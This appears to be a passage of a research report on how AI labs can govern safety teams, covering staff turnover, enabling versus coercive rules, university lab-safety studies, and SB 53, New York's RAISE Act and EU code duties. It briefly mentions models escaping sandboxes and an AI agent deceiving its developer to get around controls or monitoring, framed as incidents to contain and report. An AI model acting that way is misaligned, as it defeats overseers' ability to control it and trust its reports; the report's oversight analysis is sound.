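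Managers may be more exposed than their staff. Hussain, Scrutinio and Telhaj (2025), in *Public sector performance disclosure*, found that a change in an English secondary school's rating substantially affected the principal's pay and chance of leaving state education, but affected teachers much less. This may be partly compatible with Sims's result, since a teacher who moves to another state school leaves her employer but not the system. In *The impact of subjective school ratings on principal compensation and turnover* (2026), the same economists found that worse ratings affected principals far more than better ones did. Good research managers are hard to replace, and an AI lab that holds one responsible for every failed check should expect the manager to be the one who leaves.

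Departures can also make the next bad verdict more likely. The Nuffield Foundation's *Underperforming schools need more support to avoid downward spiral* describes a study of 580 English schools that were "stuck" with poor ratings. The study found that after the first poor rating, teacher turnover rose and the intake became more disadvantaged, which made it harder for the schools to recover. Similarly, a safety team that loses two experienced testers after a failed audit is likely to do worse in the next one.

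These studies come closest to showing cause and effect. However, all the schools were subject to inspection or grading, so the economists measured the effect of a bad result rather than the effect of having checks at all. A lab therefore cannot infer from them that it would keep more staff without audits, though it can infer that a public label on a whole team is riskier than a private list of faults to correct.

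### What scientists give up for freedom to publish

Freedom to publish is part of professional control, because colleagues elsewhere can judge only work they can see. Scientists will also accept lower salaries to have this freedom. Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, tried to estimate how much less they would accept by studying biologists who had finished their doctorates and were choosing between jobs.

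The best scientists tend to receive offers with both higher pay and more freedom, so simply comparing pay at different firms would give the wrong answer. Stern therefore compared offers made to the same person. In the working-paper version of his study, firms that allowed publication offered 25 per cent less on average than firms that did not. A firm that later withdrew this freedom would have to raise pay by a third, from 75 to 100, to make up for it.

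*The Price of Silence*, a survey of 1,400 junior life scientists, reports that they differed widely in how much extra pay they would want for a job that restricted publication. Some would have given up publishing for no extra pay. Those who valued publications mainly as a way to get their next job wanted less compensation than those who wanted to advance knowledge. More able and better-trained scientists wanted more.

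AI labs have to keep some safety findings secret. The survey suggests that restrictions on publishing will be most off-putting to the researchers who care most about the field's progress. A lab might satisfy some of them by sharing results confidentially with safety teams at other labs, although neither study tested that. Neither study followed people after they accepted a job, so they are good evidence of what attracts scientists but only indirect evidence of what keeps them.

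### When an employer changes its aims

It is hard to measure how many people leave because an employer breaks its norms, since employers rarely announce when they do. US presidential elections provide a similar change with a known date, because a new president can abruptly change a federal agency's aims while its career staff stay the same.

Alexander Bolton and his co-authors used federal career records from 1988 to 2011 to study who left government. Most civil servants stayed. Among senior officials, political factors had the most effect on those in agencies whose views differed from the president's. In some agencies, these factors raised turnover among senior staff by an estimated 30.9 per cent during the first three years of an administration. This is a relative increase, so an agency that would otherwise have lost 10 of every 100 senior officials would have lost about 13.

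The timing of elections does not depend on what officials think of their jobs, so this is better evidence than a survey of unhappy staff. But a new president changes budgets and career prospects as well as aims. Bolton and his co-authors also found signs that some lower-level executives stayed longer because vacancies above them improved their chances of promotion. A lab may see the same pattern after a dispute over safety, with headcount remaining stable while the people who objected leave and others take their places.

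### Departures from AI labs since 2024

Several people who worked on safety at AI labs have publicly explained why they resigned. In these published accounts, none of them complained of having too many rules.

The first group objected to commercial priorities. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that products had come before safety. OpenAI researcher Zoë Hitzig resigned in February 2026 over the company's plans for advertising in ChatGPT. Users had told the chatbot about their medical fears and relationship troubles, and she argued that advertising built on those conversations could create incentives to manipulate them in ways nobody yet knows how to prevent, according to Scripps News. She thought OpenAI might already be eroding its principles to keep people using the product.

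Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in the same week. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) quotes him as having "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". This could be a criticism of Anthropic, of himself or of people in general, and he did not give a specific reason for leaving. Two co-founders of the lab xAI also left within a day of each other that week. Entrepreneur included them in the same wave of departures but gave no reason for either one.

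Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, quit in September 2026 and said the companies were "gambling with our lives". He objected to what the labs are building, so better oversight of a safety team would probably not have kept him.

David Robinson's reasons for leaving OpenAI bear most directly on the choice between controls. He says he led the writing of the safety reports that accompanied the company's major launches. He resigned after three and a half years and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic, which Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) describes, relying on TechCrunch's report. He wrote that OpenAI had succeeded by trial and error, fixing problems as they appeared, and that this method guarantees occasional failures, which grow as the systems become more capable. He wanted labs to run like nuclear power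 plants or busy airports, with careful planning and enough redundancy that one person's mistake could not lead to disaster.

Plants and airports depend heavily on written procedures, independent inspections and second signatures. Robinson's departure therefore shows that experts don't always want fewer formal controls. Someone who believes the work is dangerous may find weak controls as hard to accept as a surgeon would find operating with nobody counting the instruments.

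He also argued that the debate had to go beyond particular rules and laws to the culture inside the companies. He wrote that he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aeroplanes or nuclear reactors safe. He wondered whether he should have stayed to fight for changes (what Hirschman calls "voice"), but said that he and his colleagues were too busy to consider large ones. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down, and that it was strengthening security and expanding its work with outside evaluators.

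Some departures do not fit any of these groups. In 2024 OpenAI disbanded its team on readiness for artificial general intelligence, and the team's senior adviser, Miles Brundage, resigned after more than six years. The Obsolete Newsletter presented both events as part of a wider exodus of safety-minded staff. But a team's closure can cause a resignation or result from one, so the timing alone does not show why he left. The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026 are not on the list because they did not choose to leave.

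### Why public resignations are a biased sample

People who leave over a matter of principle have a reason to say so publicly, but people who leave because they are tired of paperwork seldom do, and few newspapers would publish their accounts. Suppose that 20 researchers leave over paperwork and 20 over a broken promise. If one in 20 of the first group and half of the second explain why in public, readers will see one complaint about paperwork and ten about broken promises. The absence of complaints about rules in the cases above is therefore weak evidence that nobody leaves because of rules.

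Money and contracts also affect who speaks. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, a critic of OpenAI, alleged that its managers wanted people to keep quiet after leaving and could still, as of July 2025, bar former employees from ever selling equity they had already earned. A former employee who believes the company might do this has a strong reason to stay silent, whether or not it would. Anyone who hopes to work at another lab has a further reason to leave on good terms. Those who do speak may be unusually angry or brave, or already rich enough not to worry.

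Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, has urged lab employees to object loudly and sometimes to resign and speak out. He argues that companies change their behaviour partly because they fear that staff will come to see them as the bad guys, which would make it harder to keep and hire people. If he is right, the threat of departure gives professional norms some force even without a licensing board. But some leavers will then emphasise the reasons that put most pressure on the company and leave out others, such as a better offer or a quarrel with a manager.

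To measure how many people leave a team, an overseer needs to know how many were on it at the start of a period and how many of those had left by the end. A list of famous resignations doesn't include the first number. A retention rate for a whole lab takes both numbers into account, but it may hide the fact that the safety team is losing people quickly. The overseer should be especially cautious if the rate comes from an investor, who may profit when a lab looks like a good place to work. The overseer should ask how the investor identified people who left, whether the figure includes dismissals, and whether safety staff are counted separately.

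### Pay, equity and rival offers

Even a complete count of departures would not show why people left. A researcher may resign in the same month as a safety dispute because a competitor offered to double her pay, and may sincerely mention the dispute because it made the decision easier.

Pay is only one reason skilled staff stay or leave. Employees of technology startups earn much less than their peers at large established firms, but talented scientists and engineers still join them because they love the work, according to ESMT Berlin's *Talented scientists and engineers join technology startups for love of the job*. Stern's biologists also weighed pay against freedom. A lab can therefore offset a bad rule for a while by raising pay, but the more a researcher minds the rule, the larger the raise has to be.

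Equity can keep skilled staff from leaving or make it easier for them to go. A researcher who would forfeit valuable shares by leaving now may stay for another year although she has stopped believing in the work. Once she owns the shares, she can afford to go. Low attrition may therefore mean that a team is content or only that its members are waiting for their shares to vest. A cluster of resignations just after the vesting date is better explained by the shares than by anything else that happened that month.

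An overseer can separate these explanations to some extent by comparing safety researchers with other researchers at the same lab, who hold similar equity and receive offers from the same rivals. Suppose 8 per cent of each group leave in an ordinary year, but 20 per cent of the safety researchers and 14 per cent of the others leave in the year after executives override a safety finding. The market probably explains the 6-point rise among the others, and the dispute may explain the remaining 6 points of the safety researchers' 12-point rise. Sims used this method for schools, but it fails if rivals were recruiting safety researchers in particular that year. In a small team, a difference of this size could also be due to chance.

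Interviews can help explain why staff leave, which turnover figures alone do not show. Someone outside the lab's management could speak to former staff six months after they leave, when they no longer need a reference, and ask what other offers they had and what would have made them stay. The same person should ask those who stayed similar questions. If both groups complain equally about a rule, that rule probably does not explain why some left and others stayed.

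### Conditions under which each control keeps people

None of the studies in this table followed safety researchers at an AI lab, so an overseer has to judge how far each result applies to them. The ratings show how well the evidence supports a link between each control and staff staying or leaving, which is a stricter test than whether the control makes them happier.

| Control | It helps to retain staff when | Evidence | Strength |
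|---|---|---|---|
| Professional control | Staff joined for a mission and can see that their judgement makes a difference | Honig's surveys and the Detroit study; the Brazilian study of teacher autonomy | Moderate; mostly correlational, and the surveys measured intentions |
| Professional control | Staff identify strongly with their profession and answer to a fellow professional | Abernethy and Stoelwinder | Weak; one hospital, with no record of departures |
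| Professional control | The lab lets researchers publish, or pays those who mind a restriction enough to accept it | Stern; *The Price of Silence* | Good for choosing a job; indirect for staying in it |
| Professional control | The employer keeps to the aims that attracted its staff | Bolton and his co-authors; resignations from AI labs | Moderate for senior officials; weak for AI labs |
| Compliance checks | Written rules make clear what the job requires without obstructing it | Studies reviewed by Adler and Borys | Weak; correlational and contradictory, and mostly about attitudes |
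| Compliance checks | A failed check brings help from a capable manager and no public label for the whole team | Sims; Feng and colleagues; the New York study | Strong that a failing grade can change turnover; suggestive that the manager's response decides the direction |
| Compliance checks | Staff think the work is dangerous and want safeguards that do not depend on one person | Robinson's account | Very weak; one person's stated reasons |

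## Writing rules that experts will follow

Studies conflict on how professionals feel about written rules, which led Adler and Borys to distinguish two kinds of rule. An enabling rule helps competent people do their work, and they can question or adapt it. Managers write a coercive rule to force effort or obedience, and it leaves the people it binds no room for judgement. A lab can write either kind of rule about the same experiment, so it can often make a rule more acceptable without making it less strict.

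### Four features of an enabling rule

Adler and Borys took the idea from the design of machines. In the 1970s Xerox's photocopiers became so complicated that people often walked away from a paper jam instead of clearing it. The company had hoped to build a copier that needed no intelligence from its user, and one of its television commercials showed a monkey operating one. But the machines kept breaking down, so Xerox redesigned them to show users how the parts worked and which ones they could safely touch. Jams then became a small problem, even if they happened as often as before.

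A written procedure also fails in any case its writer did not foresee. Adler and Borys named four features that help people cope when this happens.

Repair means that the people who use a procedure can fix problems themselves. At one company Adler and Borys studied, engineers wrote the procedures and workers had to sign them like contracts. The workers thought this was meant to protect managers from blame, and they secretly worked around the procedures. At NUMMI, a California car plant that used Toyota's methods, workers timed their own tasks and wrote the procedures with their supervisors. If a worker departed from the written method, supervisors took it as a sign that the worker needed training or the method needed changing.

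A procedure has internal transparency if users can see how it works and why each step is there. The company with the signed procedures gave the reasons only to its engineers. A product development manual could do better by including the best version so far of every document it requires, along with the blank forms. At one organisation, design teams competed to have their documents chosen. A safety team could likewise include its best capability reports in its manual, since a good report teaches a newcomer more than an empty template.

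Global transparency means users understand the wider system around their own task. In some companies, an employee who submits a suggestion doesn't know who judges it or why they turn it down. NUMMI's managers explained the whole process to every worker, because they wanted many small suggestions rather than a few valuable ones. A researcher who asks permission to run an experiment likewise needs to know who reads her request and what they look for.

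Flexibility lets users depart from the standard sequence when the case calls for it. When they were short of time, engineers at another company secretly skipped steps in the procedure for minor product changes. A task force found that some of those steps were unnecessary in some cases. It replaced the single procedure with four and added guidance on which to choose, so the engineers could take short cuts openly. If the managers had only punished the skipping, they would not have learned which steps were unnecessary, and the engineers would have had more reason to hide dangerous omissions as well as harmless ones.

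### One rule, written twice

Suppose a safety team needs a rule on approving hazardous experiments, such as training a model to evade safeguards. A coercive version might read:

> No researcher may begin a hazardous experiment without written approval from the safety office. Applicants must complete all twelve items on the form. The office will reject incomplete forms. Researchers who depart from an approved plan will face discipline.

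An enabling version takes longer to write:

> An experiment is hazardous if the model might get out of its sandbox, or if its output could help someone cause serious harm. Get the containment reviewer's approval before you start one, because a mistake may be impossible to undo. If you are repeating an approved experiment with the same model and sandbox, confirm that nothing has changed and run the network test. The reviewer will answer the same day. If the experiment is new but the sandbox is not, complete the checklist, and the reviewer will answer within two working days. If the sandbox is new, or the model has abilities its designers did not plan for, go through the design with the reviewer and a second researcher, and allow a week. Each item on the checklist comes with its reason and a past fault it would have caught. If an item does not fit your experiment, propose another precaution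 with the same purpose, and the reviewer will accept it or explain why not. Nobody may skip the network test. If something unexpected happens, stop the run and secure the sandbox, then tell the reviewer. The team's page shows the status of your request and the reasons for earlier decisions. The team and the reviewer revise this rule every three months.

Both versions forbid anyone to start without approval. The second is stricter in one respect, because it specifies a test that nobody may skip, whereas the first treats a missing network test and a missing signature alike. The second also includes instructions for when an experiment goes wrong. Under the first, a researcher might hesitate to stop a run early because that would depart from the approved plan.

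The three routes also put the reviewer's time to better use. If every review takes an hour, 30 reviews a month take 30 hours. Suppose instead that 18 are repeats that take ten minutes each, nine are new experiments that take an hour each, and three need a new sandbox and take four hours each. The total falls only to 24 hours, but the three most dangerous experiments now get 12 hours of review instead of three.

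A researcher in a hurry may be tempted to describe a new experiment as a repeat. The lab should therefore audit a random sample of requests sent through the quickest route and temporarily close that route to anyone who misuses it.

Managers can also turn an enabling rule into a coercive one without changing its wording. One company in Adler and Borys's article introduced a tracking system to show everyone the progress of changes to its products. Within months, some managers were using it to pressure their own engineers and disparage rival departments, and a senior manager had to insist that people use such procedures as "tools, not weapons". Adler and Borys also cite a 1983 study of a police force by Gaines and Jermier, in which how flexibly managers interpreted the procedures strongly predicted officers' emotional exhaustion, while the amount of formalisation had little to do with it. A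 lab should therefore choose its containment reviewer at least as carefully as the wording of its rules.

### When the lab and the researcher want different things

Adler and Borys wrote that enabling rules are "unavailable" when an organisation's goals diverge from those of its employees. Such rules depend on what psychologists call identification, in which a person follows a rule because she has adopted its purpose as her own. Identification lies between enjoying a task for its own sake and doing it out of fear or guilt. Research on education that they cite suggests that identification helps learning and reduces anxiety almost as much as enjoyment does. But someone who does not share a rule's purpose may use an explanation of how the rule works to get round it.

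Safety researchers and their employer both want a dangerous model to stay in its sandbox, so an enabling rule suits containment. Their interests may conflict when a test goes badly three weeks before a launch. A rule against deleting runs or delaying reports to the committee that decides on release should allow no shortcuts or alternatives. Such a rule can be coercive for executives but enabling for testers, who may welcome it because it mainly restrains the executives who might pressure them.

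The sociologist Alvin Gouldner sorted rules by the interests behind them. Safety rules served both managers and workers, while a rule against taking company property gave one side a right to punish the other. Adler and Borys replied that a bad rule can itself create the conflict. An overseer who catches researchers evading a containment rule should therefore not assume that they care little about containment, since they may only think that the required form is useless.

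People also need to feel safe before they will help improve a rule. Adler and Borys list several conditions for this, including some job security and a way for employees to speak up. A researcher who expects to be fired for skipping a step will not tell anyone that the step was unnecessary.

This theory is plausible, but Adler and Borys gave examples of it and did not test it. They describe expert workplaces with many rules and committed staff, such as Toshiba's software factory, where managers standardised methods and tracked projects daily, apparently without alienating the developers. They also mention Texas Instruments, where similar discipline became coercive in the early 1980s. But someone who already believes the theory can easily classify the rules at any happy workplace as enabling. The theory is also mainly about how people feel, while an overseer needs to know what they do.

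### How scientists resisted safety inspections

Safety rules are hard to enforce in university laboratories, because the scientists in charge have high status and know more about the work than the inspectors do. In December 2008 Sheri Sangji, a 23-year-old technician at the University of California, Los Angeles, spilled a chemical that burns on contact with air. She was not wearing a lab coat. Her sweater caught fire, and she died 18 days later. Two months before the accident, inspectors had told the professor in charge that people in his laboratory were working without lab coats, but he did not correct the problem and the university's safety staff did not follow up. Prosecutors later charged him and the university.

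In *Rank Has Its Privileges*, Basbug, Cavicchi and Silbey (2022) asked why scientists ignore such warnings. They analysed 5,057 safety violations that inspectors recorded in 236 laboratories at a US research university between 2006 and 2010. They found that, after adjusting for the laboratory's size, its department and how much its head published, laboratories run by tenured professors had about 2.9 more violations than those run by untenured ones.

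The difference between tenured and untenured professors was no longer statistically significant once Basbug and colleagues accounted for research funding. They estimated that professors with twice as much funding had about half a violation more, compared with an average of 6.6. Violations also tended to rise with funding within the same laboratory over time, but the evidence for this was weak (p < 0.10). A well-funded laboratory may simply have more equipment for an inspector to find fault with, and an untidy bench adds as much to the count as mishandled chemical waste.

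Interviews with safety staff help explain the pattern. Some prominent scientists denied that the rules were relevant to them. Others disputed the findings, including one who sent an inspector a long, angry email saying his laboratory had no such problems. Still others delegated the repairs to a student or laboratory manager and took no further interest. These are the inspectors' accounts of people who had been rude to them, and the scientists might have described the same events differently. Basbug and colleagues also stress that only a small minority behaved like this.

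If a laboratory failed repeated inspections, its head received a third letter warning that the university would close the laboratory and tell its federal funders. This letter always worked, although Basbug and colleagues found no record that the university had ever closed a laboratory over safety. A severe penalty can therefore be effective even if it is never used, at least until someone tests the threat.

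A member of the safety staff sat for two hours beside a head of department who never took his compulsory online training, while he worked through it and complained about the parts that would not work in his laboratory. By the end he had learned some things about chemical waste and suggested better ways to handle biological waste. Unlike the letters, which produced only obedience, this meeting also led to improvements in the rules. Because it took two hours for one scientist, this approach makes sense only for the few people who resist everything else.

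An AI lab may have similar trouble with a famous researcher who attracts recruits and investors. A team's average compliance rate would hide one such person's noncompliance. An overseer should look separately at the records of the people the lab would least like to lose, and have any bad news delivered by someone senior enough to overrule them.

### The staff who closed the gap

Even scientists who want to obey a rule may not know what it requires. *Governing the gap* (Huising and Silbey, 2011) describes six years of fieldwork at a research university with more than 500 laboratories, which the paper calls Eastern. In 1999, federal inspectors recorded over 3,000 environmental violations there in five days. Nearly all were minor. The serious fault was that nobody could show who was responsible for what. To settle the matter, Eastern promised to build a safety management system. The university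 made professors responsible for their own laboratories and hired coordinators to inspect the laboratories and help the professors comply.

The coordinators soon found they could not answer the scientists' questions. They had to check whether chemicals were stored appropriately when not in use, but their checklist did not define "appropriately" or "in use." When one coordinator asked a safety specialist how many feet of a corridor had to be clear, the specialist said it depended on the corridor. This was probably true, but a city inspector had recently emptied a whole building because of blocked corridors, and scientists with experiments in progress wanted a number.

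A harder question was what people could pour down the sink. The university's specialists had given conflicting advice for years. The coordinators investigated the question together at weekly meetings, which a senior administrator had set up so that they could support one another. They asked scientists, maintenance staff and colleagues at other universities. One coordinator's spouse told them how much bleach it takes to decontaminate blood. They also found that some scientists were pouring chemicals down the sink because they believed a treatment system in the basement would purify them.

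One old building once had such a system. Several others, built in the 1960s, had tanks of limestone chips that neutralised acid, but later renovations removed some tanks and disconnected others. Scientists learned to use the sinks in a building where this was safe, kept the habit when they moved, and taught it to their students. The specialists knew which buildings had tanks but never explained that their advice depended on the tanks.

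A safety procedure copied from another organisation may not work without the people and equipment that supported it there. A sandbox checklist may work at one lab because an engineer is always on call to fix the problems it reveals, or because the staff who wrote it know what each item is for. A second lab that copies only the list will have neither the engineer nor that knowledge. This may also partly explain why surgical checklists helped Ontario's hospitals less than they helped the hospitals in the original study. A lab that borrows a checklist should ask the lab that wrote it which people and equipment each item relies on, and test the items on its own systems.

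The coordinators eventually had a sticker put above the laboratory sinks. It listed 11 categories of substance that people could pour away, and everything else had to go into bottles for a waste contractor. The specialists objected that no single list could be right for every laboratory and that this one would create unnecessary waste. The coordinators agreed the list was imperfect, but they preferred a cautious rule that everyone could follow. They could still make exceptions where a laboratory had its own purifying drain.

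Huising and Silbey call this approach relational regulation. Its practitioners accept that conduct will never match a written rule exactly, and use their relationships across an organisation to keep it close to the rule. They compare difficulties with one another, ask anyone who might know something, piece together the conflicting answers and settle on a workable compromise. No manual had told the coordinators to do this. Senior administrators did not notice that the coordinators were working together, and praised the best of them as talented individuals. Managers who make the same mistake could easily abolish the weekly meetings to save time.

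Middle-ranking staff may be well placed to write rules that experts will follow. In *The Clash of Professional Autonomy and Regulatory Compliance*, a Russell Sage Foundation interview, Silbey says that experts who work with little supervision tend to see safety rules as obstacles, while junior staff tend to see them as threats. People between them, who have some expertise and deal with regulators often, can more easily adapt a rule to local conditions. In an AI lab, this could be a research engineer who has run capability tests and now spends half of each week on containment. A junior administrator would struggle to judge the experiments, and a leading scientist would probably have little patience for the practical details of containment.

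Huising and Silbey thought the coordinators' success also depended on three conditions at Eastern. Outside inspectors were going to return, the coordinators had plenty of unscheduled time, and their managers let them investigate as they liked. An AI lab may find unscheduled time the hardest of these to provide, since it looks like waste in the weeks before a launch.

In the seventh year, the federal agency declared Eastern compliant. It knew that people still broke some rules some of the time, but was satisfied that the university could now detect violations and respond. The declaration is limited evidence of safety, because Eastern had no record of spills or toxic emissions even before the 1999 inspection. The coordinators made the laboratories easier to account for, but the study doesn't show whether they prevented an accident. Coordinators are also not enough on their own. The university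 that Basbug and colleagues studied had them too, and its best-funded scientists still ignored the reports.

### Whether people write weak rules for themselves

One objection to enabling rules is that researchers who help write them will make them easy to satisfy, and events at Eastern support this. *Constructing Consequences for Noncompliance* (Huising and Silbey, 2013) describes how professors, safety staff, administrators and a lawyer negotiated the penalties for breaking safety rules there. Over hundreds of hours of discussion, the penalty guidelines grew from two pages to twelve. Much of the added text was qualifications and principles, such as that no incident carried a "mandatory sentence".

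The rules were weakest in their treatment of minor incidents. The response would begin with a conversation, with no written record. One committee member pointed out that five people could each warn the same person about the same fault without anyone realising it was a repeat. But the laboratories' staff wanted no record, and the committee gave way. The staff also kept the results of their weekly self-inspections out of the central database. Repetition could make a minor incident a more serious one, so without records the heavier penalties would rarely apply. Huising and Silbey concluded that the system shielded professors from the responsibility it was supposed to give them.

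The outside auditors did not discover this. Beforehand, the safety staff held a practice audit and chose scientists who were likely to do badly, partly so that the real auditors would be less likely to pick them. The auditors then found Eastern fully compliant, although they also found that many professors knew little about the system.

Some of the leniency was fair. Many of the faults that inspectors kept finding, such as broken eyewash stations, could be repaired only by the university's slow facilities office, so a strict code would have punished scientists for other people's delays. The penalties for very serious incidents were severe, and included closing a laboratory and dismissing those involved. Huising and Silbey thought that the laboratories reached a high standard of safety, but they credited the support staff who noticed and dealt with problems, rather than the code.

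Rewriting rules that researchers have drafted can also do harm. When Eastern's lawyer edited the committee's finished draft, many of her changes only corrected grammar. But the members believed she was ignoring important subtleties in their proposals, and were so offended that they stopped taking part for a long time. A lab that asks researchers for advice and then quietly rewrites it may end up with less cooperation than if it had never asked.

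The best answer to the objection is to let researchers write the method and have someone outside the team set the terms on which they are judged. Researchers know which precautions work, so they should draft the sandbox checklist and propose alternatives to its items. The outsider should decide which tests are compulsory, what goes on record and when a repeated fault becomes serious. If Eastern had done this, the scientists could still have had their friendly conversations about minor faults, but the fifth person to give a warning would have known about the four earlier warnings.

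The lab can also test a draft rule before adopting it by applying it to the incidents and near misses of the previous two years. If the old rule would have caught nine of them and the draft would catch six, the people who wrote it should have to justify the three it misses. They may have a good reason, for instance that those cases were harmless, but if they cannot give one, they have written the rule for their own convenience.

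## Checks that AI labs already face

Legislators and regulators already set some of the standards that outsiders use to judge AI labs. Most of their checks apply to the company or to each of its models. Only a few apply directly to the safety team, but its researchers have to supply much of the evidence for the rest.

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its heaviest duties fall on developers that have begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Kodama and Chen's *Frontier AI safety regulations* (2026), METR's guide for lab staff, it resembles SB 53 but requires a more detailed safety framework. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi,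 Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies a yearly audit, starting in 2028, as its main addition to the other two laws.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and others have signed the EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, which explains how a developer can comply with the AI Act. A company that declines to sign, as Meta did, must show that it complies in some other way.

| Check | What it applies to | What the safety team has to supply |
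|---|---|---|
| Safety framework (all four) | The company | Danger thresholds, test methods and precautions |
| Transparency report (California, Illinois) | Each new or substantially changed model | Summaries of risk assessments and of outside evaluators' part in them |
| Summary of risks from internal use (California, Illinois) | The company's own use of its models | A regular assessment for the state |
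| Incident report (all four) | The company and the model | The facts, before a deadline |
| Evaluation standards (EU) | Each model | Tests that had enough time, access and staff |
| Whistleblower protection (California, Illinois, EU) | Safety staff, and often other employees | Nothing; staff gain a right to report |
| Risk culture (EU) | Safety staff and their managers | Evidence that people can challenge decisions |

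### Holding a lab to its own framework

California's SB 53 requires a lab's published framework to cover ten topics, including how the lab defines its danger thresholds, protects unreleased model weights and handles risks from its own use of its models. The lab writes its own thresholds and precautions, probably with a good deal of help from its safety researchers. Once it publishes them it must comply, and the state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for any company large enough to owe it.

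A dispute over one OpenAI model shows how hard such rules can be to apply. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 a watchdog group claimed OpenAI had broken SB 53 with its model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that its framework did not require the safeguards in question, because the model could not work autonomously over long periods. It had not found that ability in its tests, and internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed. But OpenAI had acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the organisation Encode, thought the company had failed to follow its plan and would not admit it.

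An official cannot settle this dispute from the framework alone, because the answer depends on how good the substitute tests were. The rule applied only if the company's own experts reached a particular judgement. A framework would be easier to enforce if it named the test that decides each condition and the precaution that applies when the test is inconclusive.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances, much as Bosk's surgeons forgave honest mistakes. A lab should therefore be safe if it publishes a wrong result from a reasonable test, but not if it knows the result is wrong. However, no researcher has to sign the report. The company publishes it and pays any penalty, so the law does not penalise the individual who hid a result, whereas a professional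 licensing system would.

### What the team must report, and how fast

When a lab releases a new model, its transparency report must summarise the risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. The lab can remove trade secrets and security details, but must describe the kind of material it removed and keep the full text for five years. The lab also sends California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months. In Illinois, such summaries go to the state's emergency management agency, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026).

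Incident reports have tighter deadlines. California allows 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. In California and Illinois, a lab has 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The EU's deadlines range from two days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other kinds of serious harm. In Illinois, the 72 hours begin once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. A researcher who spends a week confirming her suspicion before telling anyone could therefore put her employer in breach. The lab needs an internal rule requiring researchers to report suspicious findings to a named person at once, along with any doubts about them.

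The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. Suppose an AI agent hacks another company but injures nobody and does modest damage. In California, this counts as a critical safety incident only if the agent deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must also have occurred outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A clerk could establish that the agent broke in, but someone who understands the model would have to decide whether the rest of the definition applies.

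Under the EU code, evaluators should also have adequate computing power, staff and access to the model, which may include a version with few safeguards. The code recommends at least 20 business days (four weeks) of access before release, and a tester can cite this recommendation to a manager who wants to rush the testing. For most new models, the lab must also engage independent outside evaluators and give them adequate resources.

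### Legal protection for safety staff

California's SB 53 gives special protection to "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Most capability testers would probably qualify, but a researcher who studies how to read a model's reasoning might have to argue that they do.

Under SB 53, a lab may not punish a covered employee for reporting what she has reasonable cause to believe is a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe from the lab's activities, or a violation of SB 53 itself. She can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, her superiors or a colleague with authority to investigate. The protection does not cover reports to journalists or outside evaluators, so a researcher who tells an evaluator more than her employer allows needs another source of protection.

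Large labs must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. Anyone who uses it receives a monthly update on the investigation. Officers and directors see the reports at least once a quarter, except for anyone accused in a report.

A researcher who sues over retaliation must show that her disclosure more likely than not contributed to the company's action against her. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate reasons. This rule could decide a case in which the employer cites a policy breach and the researcher disputes it, as happened at OpenAI in October 2026. But it helps only someone who had made a protected disclosure.

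Kodama and Chen explain that an older law protects employees in California who fall outside the definition if they report a violation of SB 53 to a government agency or to someone at the company who can correct it. A lab violates SB 53 if it breaks its own framework, so what a researcher can safely report depends partly on how precisely the lab wrote that framework. If the lab promised that testers would use the best tools available, a tester who learns that managers ordered a weak set-up can report a broken promise. She has a much weaker basis for a report if the lab promised only "appropriate testing".

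The EU code comes closest to turning a professional norm into a formal duty. Its signatories commit to promoting a healthy risk culture, in which staff can challenge decisions about risk and have channels for raising concerns. People who manage risk must be independent, have enough resources, and have incentives to estimate risk correctly. An assessor can check budgets and channels from records, and can ask whether testers hold equity that gains value from a launch, which is hard to reconcile with an incentive to estimate risk correctly.

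It is harder to check whether people feel free to object. A lab could produce the minutes of an open meeting at which nobody dared to speak. An assessor would learn more by interviewing staff privately. The code helps here because its signatories also promise not to retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about serious risks, and they accept that poor appraisals and a hostile workplace count as retaliation. Managers who want to punish a dissenter without dismissing her are likely to use these methods.

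### Who could audit a lab

From 2028, a large AI developer in Illinois must hire an independent auditor each year to check its compliance with the state's AI safety law and assess its internal controls. The auditor must have demonstrated expertise in AI model safety and no financial conflicts of interest, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The audit report must explain each departure from the law and recommend improvements. A developer that skips the audit risks a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

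The developer receives the full report. Within 30 days it must publish a redacted copy and send that copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. If the auditor finds a serious security weakness, there is good reason to hide the details from the public, but the officials who enforce the law might not see them either.

Federal law could displace these requirements. Levi and colleagues note that the Trump administration strongly opposes state laws on AI developers, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. So far the White House has obtained promises from companies rather than a federal law. NDTV Profit reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors in September 2026, but the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

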